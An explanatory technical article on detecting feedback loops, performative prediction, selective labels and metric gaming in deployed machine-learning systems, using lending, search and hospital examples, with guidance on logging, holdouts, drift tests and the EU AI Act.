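# Detecting feedback loops and metric gaming in deployed machine-learning systems

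## How predictions come back as data and targets come to be gamed

A deployed machine-learning model can change the data it later receives. In *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2013) illustrate this with a hypothetical search engine, an example they call caricatured. The engine's owners want to estimate how "newsy" each search result is, that is, how relevant it is to people who want to read the news. They fit a model to old records, in which newsy results tended to have a high click-through rate (the share of viewers who click on a result). The engine then starts to feature results with high scores. People click more on a featured result, and the extra clicks raise its next newsiness score, which keeps it featured even if the page itself hasn't changed.

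The same arrangement can create a second problem, because publishers who learn that clicks bring promotion can write headlines that draw clicks regardless of what the article contains. Scores then rise without readers getting any more news. Anyone who runs or audits such a system needs ways to detect both problems, which are easy to confuse with each other and with ordinary change in the world.

### Basic terms

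A model is a formula or program that takes facts about a case and returns a prediction. Its adjustable numbers are called parameters. The facts are called inputs, or features, and in the search engine they include the click-through rate. The label is the outcome the model should predict, such as whether the page really was news. Training means choosing parameters so that predictions on past cases come close to their labels, and a loss function sets the penalty for each error. Retraining repeats the process on newer cases.

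A feedback loop is a causal path from a model's output to its own later inputs, labels or training data. The newsiness loop occurs without retraining, because the formula stays fixed and only its input changes. If the owners later retrain on records from the period when the engine was featuring pages, the output also feeds back through the training data. Researchers distinguish five types of loop by where the output re-enters the system. A related concept is performativity, which means that a prediction changes the outcome or the population it is about.

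Drift is a change over time in the distribution of inputs, the distribution of outcomes, or the relation between them. If X is the inputs and Y is the outcome, a change in P(X) means that different cases arrive, while a change in P(Y given X), called concept drift, means that the same kind of case now turns out differently. Either kind can be external, meaning it would have happened without the model, or model-induced, meaning the model's own outputs caused it. The table combines these two distinctions and gives medical examples, three of which come from *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025).

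| | Different cases arrive: P(X) changes | Same cases, different outcomes: P(Y given X) changes |
|---|---|---|
| External drift | The population ages | Better equipment raises survival among similar patients |
| Model-induced drift | A triage tool alters which patients come in, and when | A "high-risk" score prompts follow-up care, which prevents the readmission |

Papers use drift terms differently. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) uses "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution of X and Y, and calls external drift "intrinsic" and model-induced drift "performative".

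A proxy is a measured quantity that stands in for the one people care about, as clicks stand in for news value. Scotland's health service uses one nationally, the SPARRA score, which estimates the risk of an emergency hospital admission within the next 12 months for almost everyone in the country. Liley, Bohner and colleagues (2024) point out in *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* that lowering a patient's admission risk may not leave the patient better off. For example, long-term steroid tablets for mild asthma would reduce emergency admissions but can do unacceptable long-term damage.

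### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating loops

A self-fulfilling loop makes the predicted outcome more likely. In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) give an illustrative case about ECMO, a scarce and risky treatment in which a machine oxygenates the blood outside the body. A hospital decides to withhold ECMO from patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10 percent. A model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 predicts 9 percent for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. Doctors therefore withhold ECMO from such patients over the next five years, and the patients die. When the model is retrained on records from those years, it predicts 0 percent. This prediction fits the new records because they include no one from this group who received ECMO, so they also couldn't show any improvement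 in the treatment.

A self-defeating loop makes the predicted outcome less likely. In the other case that Balcarcel and colleagues describe, a model warns that a patient with sepsis will develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Clinicians give fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure stays stable. Suppose the model assigns a 60 percent risk to each of 100 patients and treatment halves that risk. Thirty patients deteriorate instead of 60. In a routine comparison of predictions with outcomes, the model then appears to overstate risk by a factor of two, even though it correctly predicted what would have happened without treatment.

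A feedback loop that helps patients at first can still harm them when the model is next retrained. General practitioners in Scotland have been able to see version 3 of the SPARRA score since 2012/13, and the training records for version 4 all come from after that, from 2013 to 2018. If a risk factor raises a patient's score and the doctor then intervenes successfully, the factor may look harmless in the records. A version 4 that simply replaced version 3 would underestimate the risk for patients with that factor, and could draw care away from them. Liley and colleagues raise this as a hazard but do not measure how many patients it would affect.

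Good accuracy after deployment doesn't show that a feedback loop is harmless. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients near the end of life. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and gives radiotherapy only to patients with the best predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the policy denies treatment to the patients who would have benefited from it, and they die sooner. This widens the survival gap between the two groups, so the model still separates them well.

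A feedback loop can also form when predictions change the mix of cases that arrive. When a fraud detector blocks one pattern, fraudsters switch to another, and the detector sees fewer of the cases it was good at catching. Gower-Winter and colleagues call a loop self-fulfilling if a particular prediction makes similar cases more common among future inputs, and self-defeating if it makes them rarer.

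### Performative prediction

Economists argued about such effects long before machine learning. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts that Oskar Morgenstern held in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would invalidate itself by changing what people did. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that forecasters can allow for a forecast's own effect. Suppose that publishing a forecast ŷ of the share of drivers who will take a certain road produces an actual share of 0.8 − 0.5ŷ. A forecast of 0.8 then produces a share of 0.4, while a forecast of 0.533 produces 0.533 and comes true. At least one accurate forecast exists as long as the outcome varies continuously with the forecast and both lie between 0 and 1. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves a modern version,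 in which accurate prediction of social events is always feasible however the predictions influence the data, but also shows that these accurate predictions are often undesirable.

The version for trained models comes from Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*. Write θ for the parameters of the deployed model and D(θ) for the distribution of inputs and outcomes that results from deploying it. Ordinary machine learning assumes that D is the same whatever θ is. Here each model brings its own data with it, and the performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that its own use produces:

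PR(θ) = average of loss(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ).

A stable model is the best available model for the data it produces, so retraining it on those data returns the same model. An optimal model has the lowest performative risk of all candidates, each judged on the data it would produce. A system's owner can check stability by fitting the best model to current records and comparing it with the one in use. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner observe that optimality is harder to certify, because current records generally don't show how another model would have done after deployment. They compare stable models to echo chambers, where nothing people hear challenges what they already believe.

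Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between stable and optimal models with a biased coin. The input X is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the outcome is 1 with probability ½ + μX + εθX, and the model predicts ½ + θX, so ε measures how strongly the prediction moves the outcome. With squared error as the loss, the stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). If μ and ε are both 0.2, training on data from before deployment gives θ = 0.2. Repeated retraining gives 0.24, then 0.248, and converges to the stable value of 0.25. When X is +1, the stable model predicts a 75 percent chance, which matches how often the outcome occurs. The optimal model, with θ = 0.333, predicts 83 percent while the outcome occurs 77 percent of the time, but its average squared error is slightly lower, at 0.1833 against 0.1875. Its more extreme predictions push the outcomes further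 from even odds, which makes them easier to predict.

In the coin example the stable model is nearly as good as the optimal one. It can also be the worst model available, as Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, proved with a construction that fits in two lines once it has numbers in it:

- Deploying θ, a number between −1 and 1, makes every data point equal to z = 0.75θ, and the loss is θ²/2 − θz.
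- For any fixed z the best choice is θ = z, so each retraining multiplies θ by 0.75 and the model settles at 0, where the performative risk, −0.25θ², is at its highest.

An owner who starts at θ = 1 has a loss of −0.25. The loss rises to −0.14 after one retraining and −0.08 after the next, and it keeps climbing towards zero. Each retraining picks the best model for the latest data but makes the deployed result worse. So when retraining stops changing a model, its owner knows that the loop has settled, but not yet whether the result is good.

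The framework leaves out external drift because D(θ) depends only on the model now in use, so deploying the same model twice must produce the same data. Real records mix external drift with drift caused by the model, which is a large part of why detection is difficult.

### Metric gaming

Metric gaming means raising a measured target without a matching rise in what it is meant to measure. According to Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. An investigator can establish that gaming has happened only with an independent measure of the real goal, which is more expensive or slower to collect and is kept out of both training and the score. For the search engine, editors could read a random sample of featured pages and judge whether they are news.

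People and organisations can game the models that score them. Fybish and Susnjak describe a patient who exaggerates symptoms at the discharge interview, knowing that "high-risk" patients receive extra care after leaving hospital. Wager and colleagues mention the worry that financial firms will game any risk metric that regulators rely on. Researchers call models of such behaviour strategic classification, which Perdomo and colleagues treat as a special case of performative prediction. According to the survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), strategic models start from what each person stands to gain, whereas performative prediction assumes only that the data shift smoothly as the model changes. Some adaptation is honest. A borrower who pays off debts to get a better credit score may also become a safer borrower.

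Gaming can also come from the system's own optimisation, without anyone cheating. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the performative risk of a new model into two parts. The first is its loss on the data that the old model produced, which falls when the new model has learned those data better. The second, which they call steering, is the further change in loss once the new model's own data arrive. In the coin example, the optimal model's advantage comes entirely from steering. Its error on the stable model's data is 0.1944, worse than the stable model's 0.1875, but the shift in outcomes then lowers it by 0.0111. An owner who runs two models live and keeps the one with the better score cannot tell from that score whether the improvement came from better learning or from steering. If a video service improves its click figures by changing what people want to watch, or just by placing videos where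 people will click on them, the improvement counts as gaming to the extent that viewers are no better served.

The source of the labels used in retraining helps determine whether a feedback loop corrects gaming or reinforces it. Suppose an engine that features news pages favors breathless headlines. At first 200 pages have such headlines, and 100 of those pages are real news. Other publishers copy the style until 400 pages have it, still with only 100 real news pages among them. If editors read the pages and label them, the share labeled as news falls from 50 to 25 percent, and the next model gives the style less weight. If the label is instead "drew many clicks", the share with that label might rise from 70 percent (140 of 200) to 90 percent (360 of 400), because the engine has been featuring these pages. The next model then relies on the style more and features more pages that have it,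 which leads still more publishers to copy it.

In the hospital, however, the patient who exaggerated symptoms may receive the extra care and not come back, so the records link those symptoms to a good outcome. A model trained on these records may then give too low a score to the next patient who reports the same symptoms truthfully.

Wager and colleagues define feedback as the difference between a model's current prediction and the one it would have made if its earlier predictions had never been made public. If a page scores 0.70 today and would otherwise have scored 0.62, the feedback is 0.08. Nobody can observe the 0.62, and a strong correlation between yesterday's scores and today's does not reveal it, because a page that was news yesterday is probably still news today with or without a loop. They therefore add small random noise to live predictions and look for its effect on later ones.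 Detecting gaming requires the same kind of comparison, between what publishers write now and what they would have written under a different scoring rule. Any test for a loop or for gaming has to help establish whether the data would have been different if the model's output had been different.

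## Tracing the loops and recording what the tests will need

Some evidence about what would have happened under a different output is available only if the system's owner arranges to collect it before launch. Unlogged scores cannot be recovered, and once every user has received the model's output, no unaffected group remains for comparison. The owner therefore starts by tracing each path by which an output could feed back into the system, because these paths determine what to log and which cases to keep unaffected by the model.

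### Drawing the circuit

Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, draw a decision system as boxes with arrows between them, a method from dynamical systems theory (the mathematics of systems that change over time). For a lender, the drawing has seven boxes:

1. Population: of all the people who might want a loan, some apply.
2. Measurement: the lender can't observe an applicant's real ability to repay, so it collects evidence of it.
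3. Features: the evidence becomes a set of inputs, such as a credit score.
4. Model: a formula turns the features into a predicted chance of repayment.
5. Decision: the lender approves the loan if the prediction exceeds a cut-off.
6. Outcome: the borrower repays or defaults.
7. Training set: the lender stores the features and the outcome for the next retraining.

So far the arrows run only forwards. To find the loops, the owner checks whether each box's contents would differ if the lender had decided differently. If they would, the owner draws an arrow from the decision back to that box. The prediction and the decision need separate boxes because a loan officer who sees the prediction may also consider information that isn't in the features.

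Pagan and colleagues sort these return arrows into five types.

| Loop | What the decision changes | Case | Symptom to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who arrives to be scored | Non-native speakers stop using a speech recogniser that misunderstands them | A group's share of users falls after its members get worse results |
| Individual | The person's real characteristics | News recommendations shift a reader's opinions | In surveys outside the system, readers' opinions move towards the recommended articles |
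| Feature | The recorded inputs | A repaid loan raises the borrower's credit score | An input changes soon after a decision, while an outside measure of the person does not |
| Model | Which cases enter the training set | A hiring model learns about the skills only of people the firm hired | New labels come almost entirely from cases with high scores |
| Outcome | The outcome, before anyone records it | A high predicted risk brings a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely | Applicants just above and just below a pricing cut-off default at clearly different rates |

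A lender can have all five at once. Pagan and colleagues found that their list covered every example in the 24 papers they reviewed, but they expect that others may need to extend it.

They also simulated each loop on a platform that recommends a single item, such as a video, to 1,000 users in two groups. They set each user's true level of interest in the item between 0 and 1. The model estimates this interest from the share of past recommendations the user clicked, and the platform shows the item if the predicted chance of a click exceeds 0.5.

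In the sampling simulation, users who didn't get the item left, and newcomers joined each group in proportion to its current share. The less interested group shrank from 504 users to 89 after 10,000 steps. The users who stayed were keener, so a platform tracking only current users' engagement would have recorded an improvement.

The outcome loop was even harder to see in routine figures. Showing the item raised the chance of a click by 20 percent, and withholding it lowered the chance by 20 percent. After retraining, the predictions overstated one group's interest by about 0.2 and understated the other's by the same amount. The predictions still matched the clicks, so comparing the two would not have revealed the error.

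The platform initially recorded one group's interest as 0.2 too low, and the feature loop gradually corrected the error as new clicks came in. Finding a loop therefore doesn't establish harm. The researchers chose the size of every effect in these simulations, so the results show which symptoms a loop can produce but not how large they would be on a real platform. Because external drift can produce most of the same symptoms, they can help an owner decide which arrow to test first but can't prove that a loop exists.

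The drawing should also mark the boxes whose values people can change on purpose. A loan applicant who opens several credit lines to look more creditworthy changes only the features, while a student who studies harder to meet a college's published admission rule also changes their real qualification. The owner should plan an independent measure for each marked box.

### Direct and hidden loops

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, 2015) distinguishes loops by whether a single system contains the whole path. In a direct loop, a model influences the selection of its own future training data, as the lender's model does. In a hidden loop, two systems influence each other through the world. For example, one system might choose the products on a web page while another chooses the reviews beside them. If the product system improves, users click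 differently on the reviews, and the review system then learns from those clicks.

The two systems can belong to different companies. Sculley and colleagues mention stock-market models at two investment firms, where a bug in one can change how the other trades. Suppose that whenever firm A buys 100 shares, the price moves enough for firm B's model to buy 80, and that whenever B buys 100, A's model buys 50. If a bug makes A buy 100 extra shares, B buys 80, A another 40, B another 32, and so on, until A has bought about 167 extra shares. Neither firm would find this loop in a diagram of its own system, because the market price would appear there as an outside input.

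To look for hidden loops, the owner needs to know what moves each input and who uses each output. Even within one company, it is often unclear who uses an output, because another team may take a model's scores from a shared file and feed them into its own model without telling anyone. Sculley and colleagues call such users undeclared consumers and recommend access restrictions, which force them to identify themselves. They also describe a tool that labels data sources and features so that engineers can trace dependencies automatically. Such tools can't trace loops that run through other companies. For those, the owner can only list the quantities that outsiders' models also affect, such as prices, and plan a test that covers them.

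### Selective labels

A lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, in which an earlier decision determines which cases get a label. A court finds out whether a defendant reoffends on bail only if the judge grants bail, and a hospital gets a definitive diagnosis only for patients a doctor sends for testing. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) notes that the data for judging a new system come from the decision system it is meant to improve.

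The effect on measured accuracy can be large. Suppose that 10,000 people apply, the model predicts that 6,000 will repay, and the lender approves exactly those. Of the 6,000, 5,400 repay, so the model's accuracy in the lender's records is 90 percent. Suppose also that 2,400 of the 4,000 rejected applicants would have repaid. The model was right about only the other 1,600, so its true accuracy is (5,400 + 1,600)/10,000, or 70 percent. In the records, the model also appears to have found every good borrower, because only approved applicants had the chance to repay. It actually found 5,400 of the 7,800 who repaid or would have, or 69 percent.

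The lender cannot determine the 70 percent figure from its own records, which are consistent with anything from 54 percent (if every rejected applicant would have repaid) to 94 percent (if none would have). *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) makes the general point that average loss under selective labels cannot be identified without further assumptions. Medicine has the same problem. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), on detecting acute heart disease from electrocardiograms, cites a 2023 demonstration by Corbin and colleagues that testing a model only on patients with known outcomes can substantially bias its measured performance.

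Retraining only on approved cases can make the model worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) constructs an example in which every applicant would repay. Ninety percent of applicants have x = −1 and ten percent have x = +1. The model's predicted chance of repayment is 1/(1 + e^(−θx)), where θ can take any value from 0 to a limit B, and the lender approves anyone for whom θx is at least 0. With labels for all applicants, retraining would choose θ = 0 and the lender would approve everyone. But if the lender starts with any θ above 0, it approves only the people with x = +1. They all repay, so retraining on their records pushes θ up to B. With B = 3, the model gives these applicants a 95 percent chance of repaying and everyone else a 5 percent chance. The applicants don't react to the model, so the missing labels alone cause the error.

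Analysts can try to fill the gap by predicting the missing outcomes from those of approved applicants, a method called reject inference. It rests on two conditions, which *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) also uses to obtain a single estimate instead of a range:

- Among applicants with the same recorded features, approval must not depend on anything else that predicts repayment. A loan officer who turns people down because of something they said in an interview breaks this condition.
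- Every kind of applicant must have some chance of approval. A strict cut-off breaks this condition, because no one below it has a label.

De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova warn in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) that standard corrections for biased samples often fail here, even if the records contain everything the decision-maker knew. Valdrighi and colleagues propose a more cautious method, which assumes a range for each rejected applicant's probability of repaying and trains the model against the worst case in that range. In their lending experiments, this came close to retraining with every label, but the guarantee depends on the range containing the true probability.

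Differences between decision-makers can supply some of the missing labels. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the fact that a case with no label under one decision-maker might have received one under another. Suppose two loan officers are each randomly assigned 100 similar applicants. The strict officer approves 60, of whom 54 repay. The lenient officer approves the same kinds of people and 20 more, and 68 of the 80 repay. The extra 20 account for 14 repayments, so about 70 percent of the people whom only the strict officer would reject repay. This calculation requires a log of who decided each case, and it can't be used to estimate repayment among applicants whom both officers would reject.

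### What to log for each case

The table lists what an owner needs to record at the time of each prediction or decision, and what becomes impossible later without each item.

| Item | Why later tests need it | What is impossible without it |
|---|---|---|
| Case identifier, time and input values | To link a score to the same person's later inputs, and to run old cases through another model | Following a loop through the inputs; comparing each input's contribution to the scores over time |
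| Model version | To separate a change in the model from a change in the cases | Telling the effect of a retraining from a shift in the world |
| Raw score | To know the model's output before rounding, caps or added noise | Measuring whether earlier outputs moved later ones |
| Score shown | To know what people could react to | Isolating the noise in a randomised test for feedback |
| Action taken, and by whom | To separate the effect of the score from that of the treatment | Checking whether people followed the model; comparing strict and lenient decision-makers |
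| Propensity | To reweight logged cases | Estimating from the log how a different decision rule would have done |
| Label: whether, when and how someone obtained it | To find out which cases lack outcomes and which labels the model affected | Correcting for selective labels; separating clicks from editors' judgments |
| Data provenance: the source of each record and any model that influenced it | To find records that the model did not influence | Comparing retraining on influenced records with retraining on uninfluenced ones |

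The owner needs a record of both the raw and shown scores, even when they differ very little. In the noise test that Wager and colleagues devised, the owner might add 0.03 of noise to a raw score of 0.40, show 0.43, and check whether such increases raise later raw scores. If the log contains only 0.43, the owner can't tell how much of it was noise.

The propensity is the probability that a case received the prediction or action it did. A lender that approves one in twenty applicants below the cut-off should log 0.05 for each approval, so that each can represent twenty similar people in a later analysis. If the lender changes the fraction to one in ten and doesn't record when, analysts can't recover the correct weights. Under a strict cut-off, every applicant's chance of approval is either 0 or 1, and reweighting cannot supply outcomes for the people below it.

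Poor records can also look like drift. Sculley and colleagues give the example of a feature that a system logged incorrectly for a few days in September. They recommend labeling a prediction with the model that produced it and how to use it, because a bare number is easy to misread later. Inputs from other models need version numbers too. If one of those models has a systematic error, the downstream model learns to compensate for it, and an unannounced fix upstream then makes the downstream predictions less accurate.

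Provenance is the hardest item to reconstruct afterwards. Paleyes, Urma and Lawrence (2022), in *Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning*, recount that at Twitter many separate services handled data about the same user. Engineers struggled to track which service stored what, and some data existed only in logs that were hard to search. An owner who wants to know which training records a model influenced should therefore mark those records when they enter the training set.

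### Choosing a holdout

A log records only what happened with the model in use. For comparison, the owner can keep a holdout, a randomly chosen set of cases or users for which they withhold the model's output or don't act on it. Sculley and colleagues similarly suggest guarding against direct loops by randomising some decisions or shielding part of the data from the model's influence.

The drawing helps the owner choose what to randomise. A feature loop runs through one person's history, so the owner should hold out people, not visits. If a user gets recommendations on Monday and none on Tuesday, Tuesday's click history already includes Monday's effect. Hospital staff who see warnings about some patients may start to treat the others differently, which is a reason to hold out whole wards. Sampling loops and hidden loops pass through a shared population or market, so the owner may need to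 randomise by region. Larger units reduce this leakage but leave fewer independent comparisons, since an experiment on ten regions has only ten units even if millions of people live in them.

The holdout also has to last as long as the loop takes to close. An outcome loop can take effect immediately, while a sampling loop appears only after dissatisfied users have had time to leave. A lender may have to wait years to see defaults.

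To address selective labels, the lender can approve a random sample of the applicants whom the model would reject. Suppose it approves 200 of the 4,000 rejected applicants in the earlier example, and 120 of them repay. The estimated repayment rate among rejected applicants is 60 percent, with a 95 percent margin of error of about 7 percentage points. The model's overall accuracy is then 70 percent, give or take about 3 points, compared with a possible range of 54 to 94 percent based on the records alone. If each default costs $5,000 and each repaid loan earns $500, the sample costs 80 × $5,000 − 120 × $500, or $340,000. Halving the margin of error would take four times as many loans and cost about $1.4 million.

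A lender can cut this cost by sampling only applicants just below the cut-off, but then it learns nothing about those far below. A hospital may also harm patients in the holdout by withholding a useful warning, and a lender may leave people in debt by approving loans they cannot repay. Where a holdout would be unacceptable, the owner can log the model's scores for some months before launch without showing them to anyone. This gives a record free of the model's influence, but it does not show how conditions would have changed after launch without the model, so a later comparison with it mixes the model's effects with external drift.

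Holdout cases need to be marked in the provenance record. They are valuable training data, especially if they supply labels for applicants the model would reject, but a case used for training can no longer serve as an independent check. An owner who wants both can randomly split the holdout into one part for training and one for checking.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act legally requires some of this work for high-risk systems, which include models that score people's creditworthiness. Article 15(4) covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on the market. Their developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, which the Act defines as "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations", and must take suitable measures against any that arise. This wording is narrower than the five types of loop.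 A model with a fixed formula can alter its own inputs, as the newsiness score did, but on a literal reading the rule doesn't cover such a model because it does not keep learning.

Article 72 applies to high-risk systems whether or not they keep learning. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime. Where relevant, this monitoring must include the system's interaction with other AI systems, which gives providers a reason to look for hidden loops. Neither article requires a holdout or a statistical test. Other articles require automatic logs, which must generally be kept for at least six months. That minimum is too short for a lender, because many loans default later than that, and the scores would be deleted before the labels arrived.

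Most high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring and hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

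## What drift and accuracy monitors show

Most owners check a deployed model by comparing recent records with older ones. Some monitors compare the distribution of inputs or scores, which is possible as soon as cases arrive. Others compare predictions with outcomes, which is possible only once the outcomes are known. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue that hospitals should run these as two distinct statistical tests. They cite a review in which only 9 percent of the AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after deployment. Both tests can detect a change, but neither is enough to show whether the model caused it.

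### Comparing two distributions

The most widely used measure in credit scoring is the population stability index. An analyst sorts cases into bins, for example by score, and compares the share of cases in each bin when the lender built the model (q) with the share now (p). The index is

PSI = sum over all bins of (p − q) × ln(p/q).

Every term is zero or positive, so changes in different bins can't cancel out. Suppose the shares of a lender's applicants in the low, middle and high score bins change from 50, 30 and 20 percent to 40, 30 and 30 percent.

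| Score bin | Share at development | Share now | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 40% | −0.10 × ln(0.40/0.50) = 0.022 |
| Middle | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| High | 20% | 30% | 0.10 × ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.041 |
| Total | | | 0.063 |

du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, give the customary reading of the result. A value below 0.1 means no substantial change, a value from 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and anything higher means a substantial one. The lender would therefore get no alert, although the share of high scorers has grown by half.

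These cut-offs are the same regardless of the number of cases and bins. Even if nothing has changed, a random sample will differ a little from the old proportions and the index will be above zero. With 1,000 cases in three bins, the index exceeds 0.006 by chance only about one time in twenty, so 0.063 is strong evidence of a real shift. With 100 cases in ten bins, it exceeds 0.1 by chance more than a third of the time. The lender can find a suitable cut-off by drawing many simulated samples of the current size from the old proportions, calculating the index for each, and taking the value that only 5 percent of them exceed. The index becomes infinite if a bin is empty in one period but not the other.

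The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares cumulative shares instead. In the lender's table, the share of applicants who score low fell from 50 to 40 percent, and the share who score middle or below fell from 80 to 70 percent. The test statistic is the largest gap between the old and new cumulative shares, here 0.10, and the analyst works out how often chance alone would produce a gap that large. The test needs categories with a natural order, so it doesn't suit an input such as whether someone applied online, by phone or at a branch.

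Large samples cause a different problem, because the test then detects changes too small to matter. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, a bank's customers go from 50 percent male to 50.5 percent male, with 100,000 customers in each sample. The test gives a 0.15 percent probability that chance alone would produce such a gap, so the bank would have to declare its population unstable.

To avoid this, they propose a measure based on effect sizes, which doesn't grow more sensitive as the sample grows. They recommend treating values above 0.1 as practically significant. The measure comes to 0.15 for the lender's table, so the shift counts as a change under their rule but as no substantial change under the older one. Any cut-off is a judgment about how much change matters, and a claim that a population is "stable" means little unless it comes with the measure, the cut-off and the sample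 size.

The lender should also test each input separately, because two inputs can shift and push scores in opposite directions, leaving the average predicted risk unchanged. Scores can also move when people haven't changed. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, a new credit provider enters the market and checks everyone's credit record for marketing. Each check counts as a credit enquiry, so a model that treats recent enquiries as a sign of risk scores everyone as riskier. Some owners also monitor how much each input contributes to the scores.

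### Monitoring outcomes as they arrive

An owner who repeats an ordinary statistical test every week will eventually get a false alarm. If each test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and the weeks are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 93 percent. Change detectors are designed for repeated checking, and three are common.

The Drift Detection Method (DDM) tracks a model's running error rate and its standard error, and records the lowest level they have reached. Suppose the lowest level is a 10 percent error rate after 900 cases, with a standard error of 1 percentage point. DDM issues a warning when the current error rate plus its standard error reaches 12 percent, and declares drift at 13 percent. Adaptive Windowing (ADWIN) keeps a window of recent cases and tries different ways of splitting it into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ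 by more than chance would explain, ADWIN drops the older part. The window therefore grows while the data are stable and shrinks after a change.

The third is the CUSUM chart, short for cumulative sum. Suppose that a hospital's model flags patients who are likely to be back within 30 days, and that 30 percent of flagged patients did come back when the hospital validated it. The chart starts at zero and changes with each flagged patient:

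new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + 0.30 − Y),

where Y is 1 if the patient comes back and 0 otherwise. As long as the rate stays at 30 percent, the additions and subtractions balance on average. If the rate drops to 20 percent, the total climbs by an average of 0.10 per patient. The chart raises an alarm when the total crosses a control limit, which the hospital sets to keep false alarms rare over the whole monitoring period. For a 10 percent chance of a false alarm over 1,000 flagged patients, the limit is about 28, and the chart would need roughly 270 patients to detect the drop. A CUSUM chart is useful for small, lasting changes because it accumulates evidence without requiring anyone to know when the change began.

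All three procedures need labels when they track errors, so a lender that waits a year to see which loans default will get its alarm at least a year late. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) also cites a 2026 demonstration by Gower-Winter and others that the way an analyst divides a stream into windows can by itself produce apparent drift.

### One table, three possible causes

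Suppose the lender investigates its shift from 50/30/20 to 40/30/30. For every 1,000 applicants, 100 have moved from the low bin to the high one. At least three explanations fit:

- External drift: a new factory opens, and 100 people now have steady wages.
- Feedback: 100 people repaid earlier loans from this lender, which raised their credit scores.
- Gaming: 100 people heard that having several credit lines raises the score, and opened some.

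The index is 0.063 and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is 0.10 in each case, because both are calculated only from the shares. Outcomes later rule out some explanations but still leave more than one. If high scorers begin to default more often, the lender might suspect gaming, but a recession could produce the same increase.

Data can drift substantially without any feedback. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) trained a model on emergency visits to an Australian hospital in 2016 and 2017, then tested it on 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023. They ran the model on past records, so its predictions could not have influenced clinicians or the data. The stability index for the patient's presenting complaint was still above 0.25 in 23 of the 24 quarters. An alert at the highest level is therefore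 weak evidence of a feedback loop, and the lender's 0.063 shows that a loop could also operate without an alert.

Williams and colleagues also found that the model's AUC, which measures how well it ranks patients by risk, averaged 0.875 over the six years, slightly better than the 0.860 in the training period. But its average calibration error, the gap between predicted and actual rates, rose from 0.012 to 0.047, and the error in the predicted number of beds needed per day rose from almost zero to 7.4. An owner who tracked only the AUC would have missed these growing errors, which mattered for planning.

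### Causal types of drift

Barboza and colleagues explain why a distribution test cannot identify the origin of a change. They represent the world as a structural causal model, in which each variable is a function of its direct causes and random noise. Drift is a change in part of this model. They distinguish five types of drift and simulate each one, recording what happens to the inputs, the fitted relation between inputs and outcome, and a classifier's accuracy.

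| Type of drift | What changes | Example | Inputs | Fitted relation | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exogenous | A variable at the start of the causal chain | The population ages | Shift | Shifts | Low to moderate |
| Endogenous | How an intermediate variable depends on its causes | A credit bureau gives late payments more weight in its score | Shift | Shifts | Moderate to high |
| Confounder | A common cause of an input and the outcome | Patients arrive with more severe disease, which affects both who gets a drug and who recovers | Shift | Shifts | Moderate |
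| Target | How the outcome depends on its direct causes | Patients develop resistance to a drug | No shift | Shifts | Moderate to high |
| Structural | Which variables affect which | A new tax begins to influence demand | Varies | Varies | Varies |

The simulated streams had 20,000 cases, with a change every 2,000. In Barboza and colleagues' summary, exogenous, endogenous and confounder drift all shift both the inputs and the fitted relation, and their ranges for loss of accuracy overlap. An analyst with real data who doesn't know what changed could not reliably tell these three apart. Target drift is easier to recognise because the inputs stay the same. The summary therefore supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that each type of drift leaves a characteristic signature.

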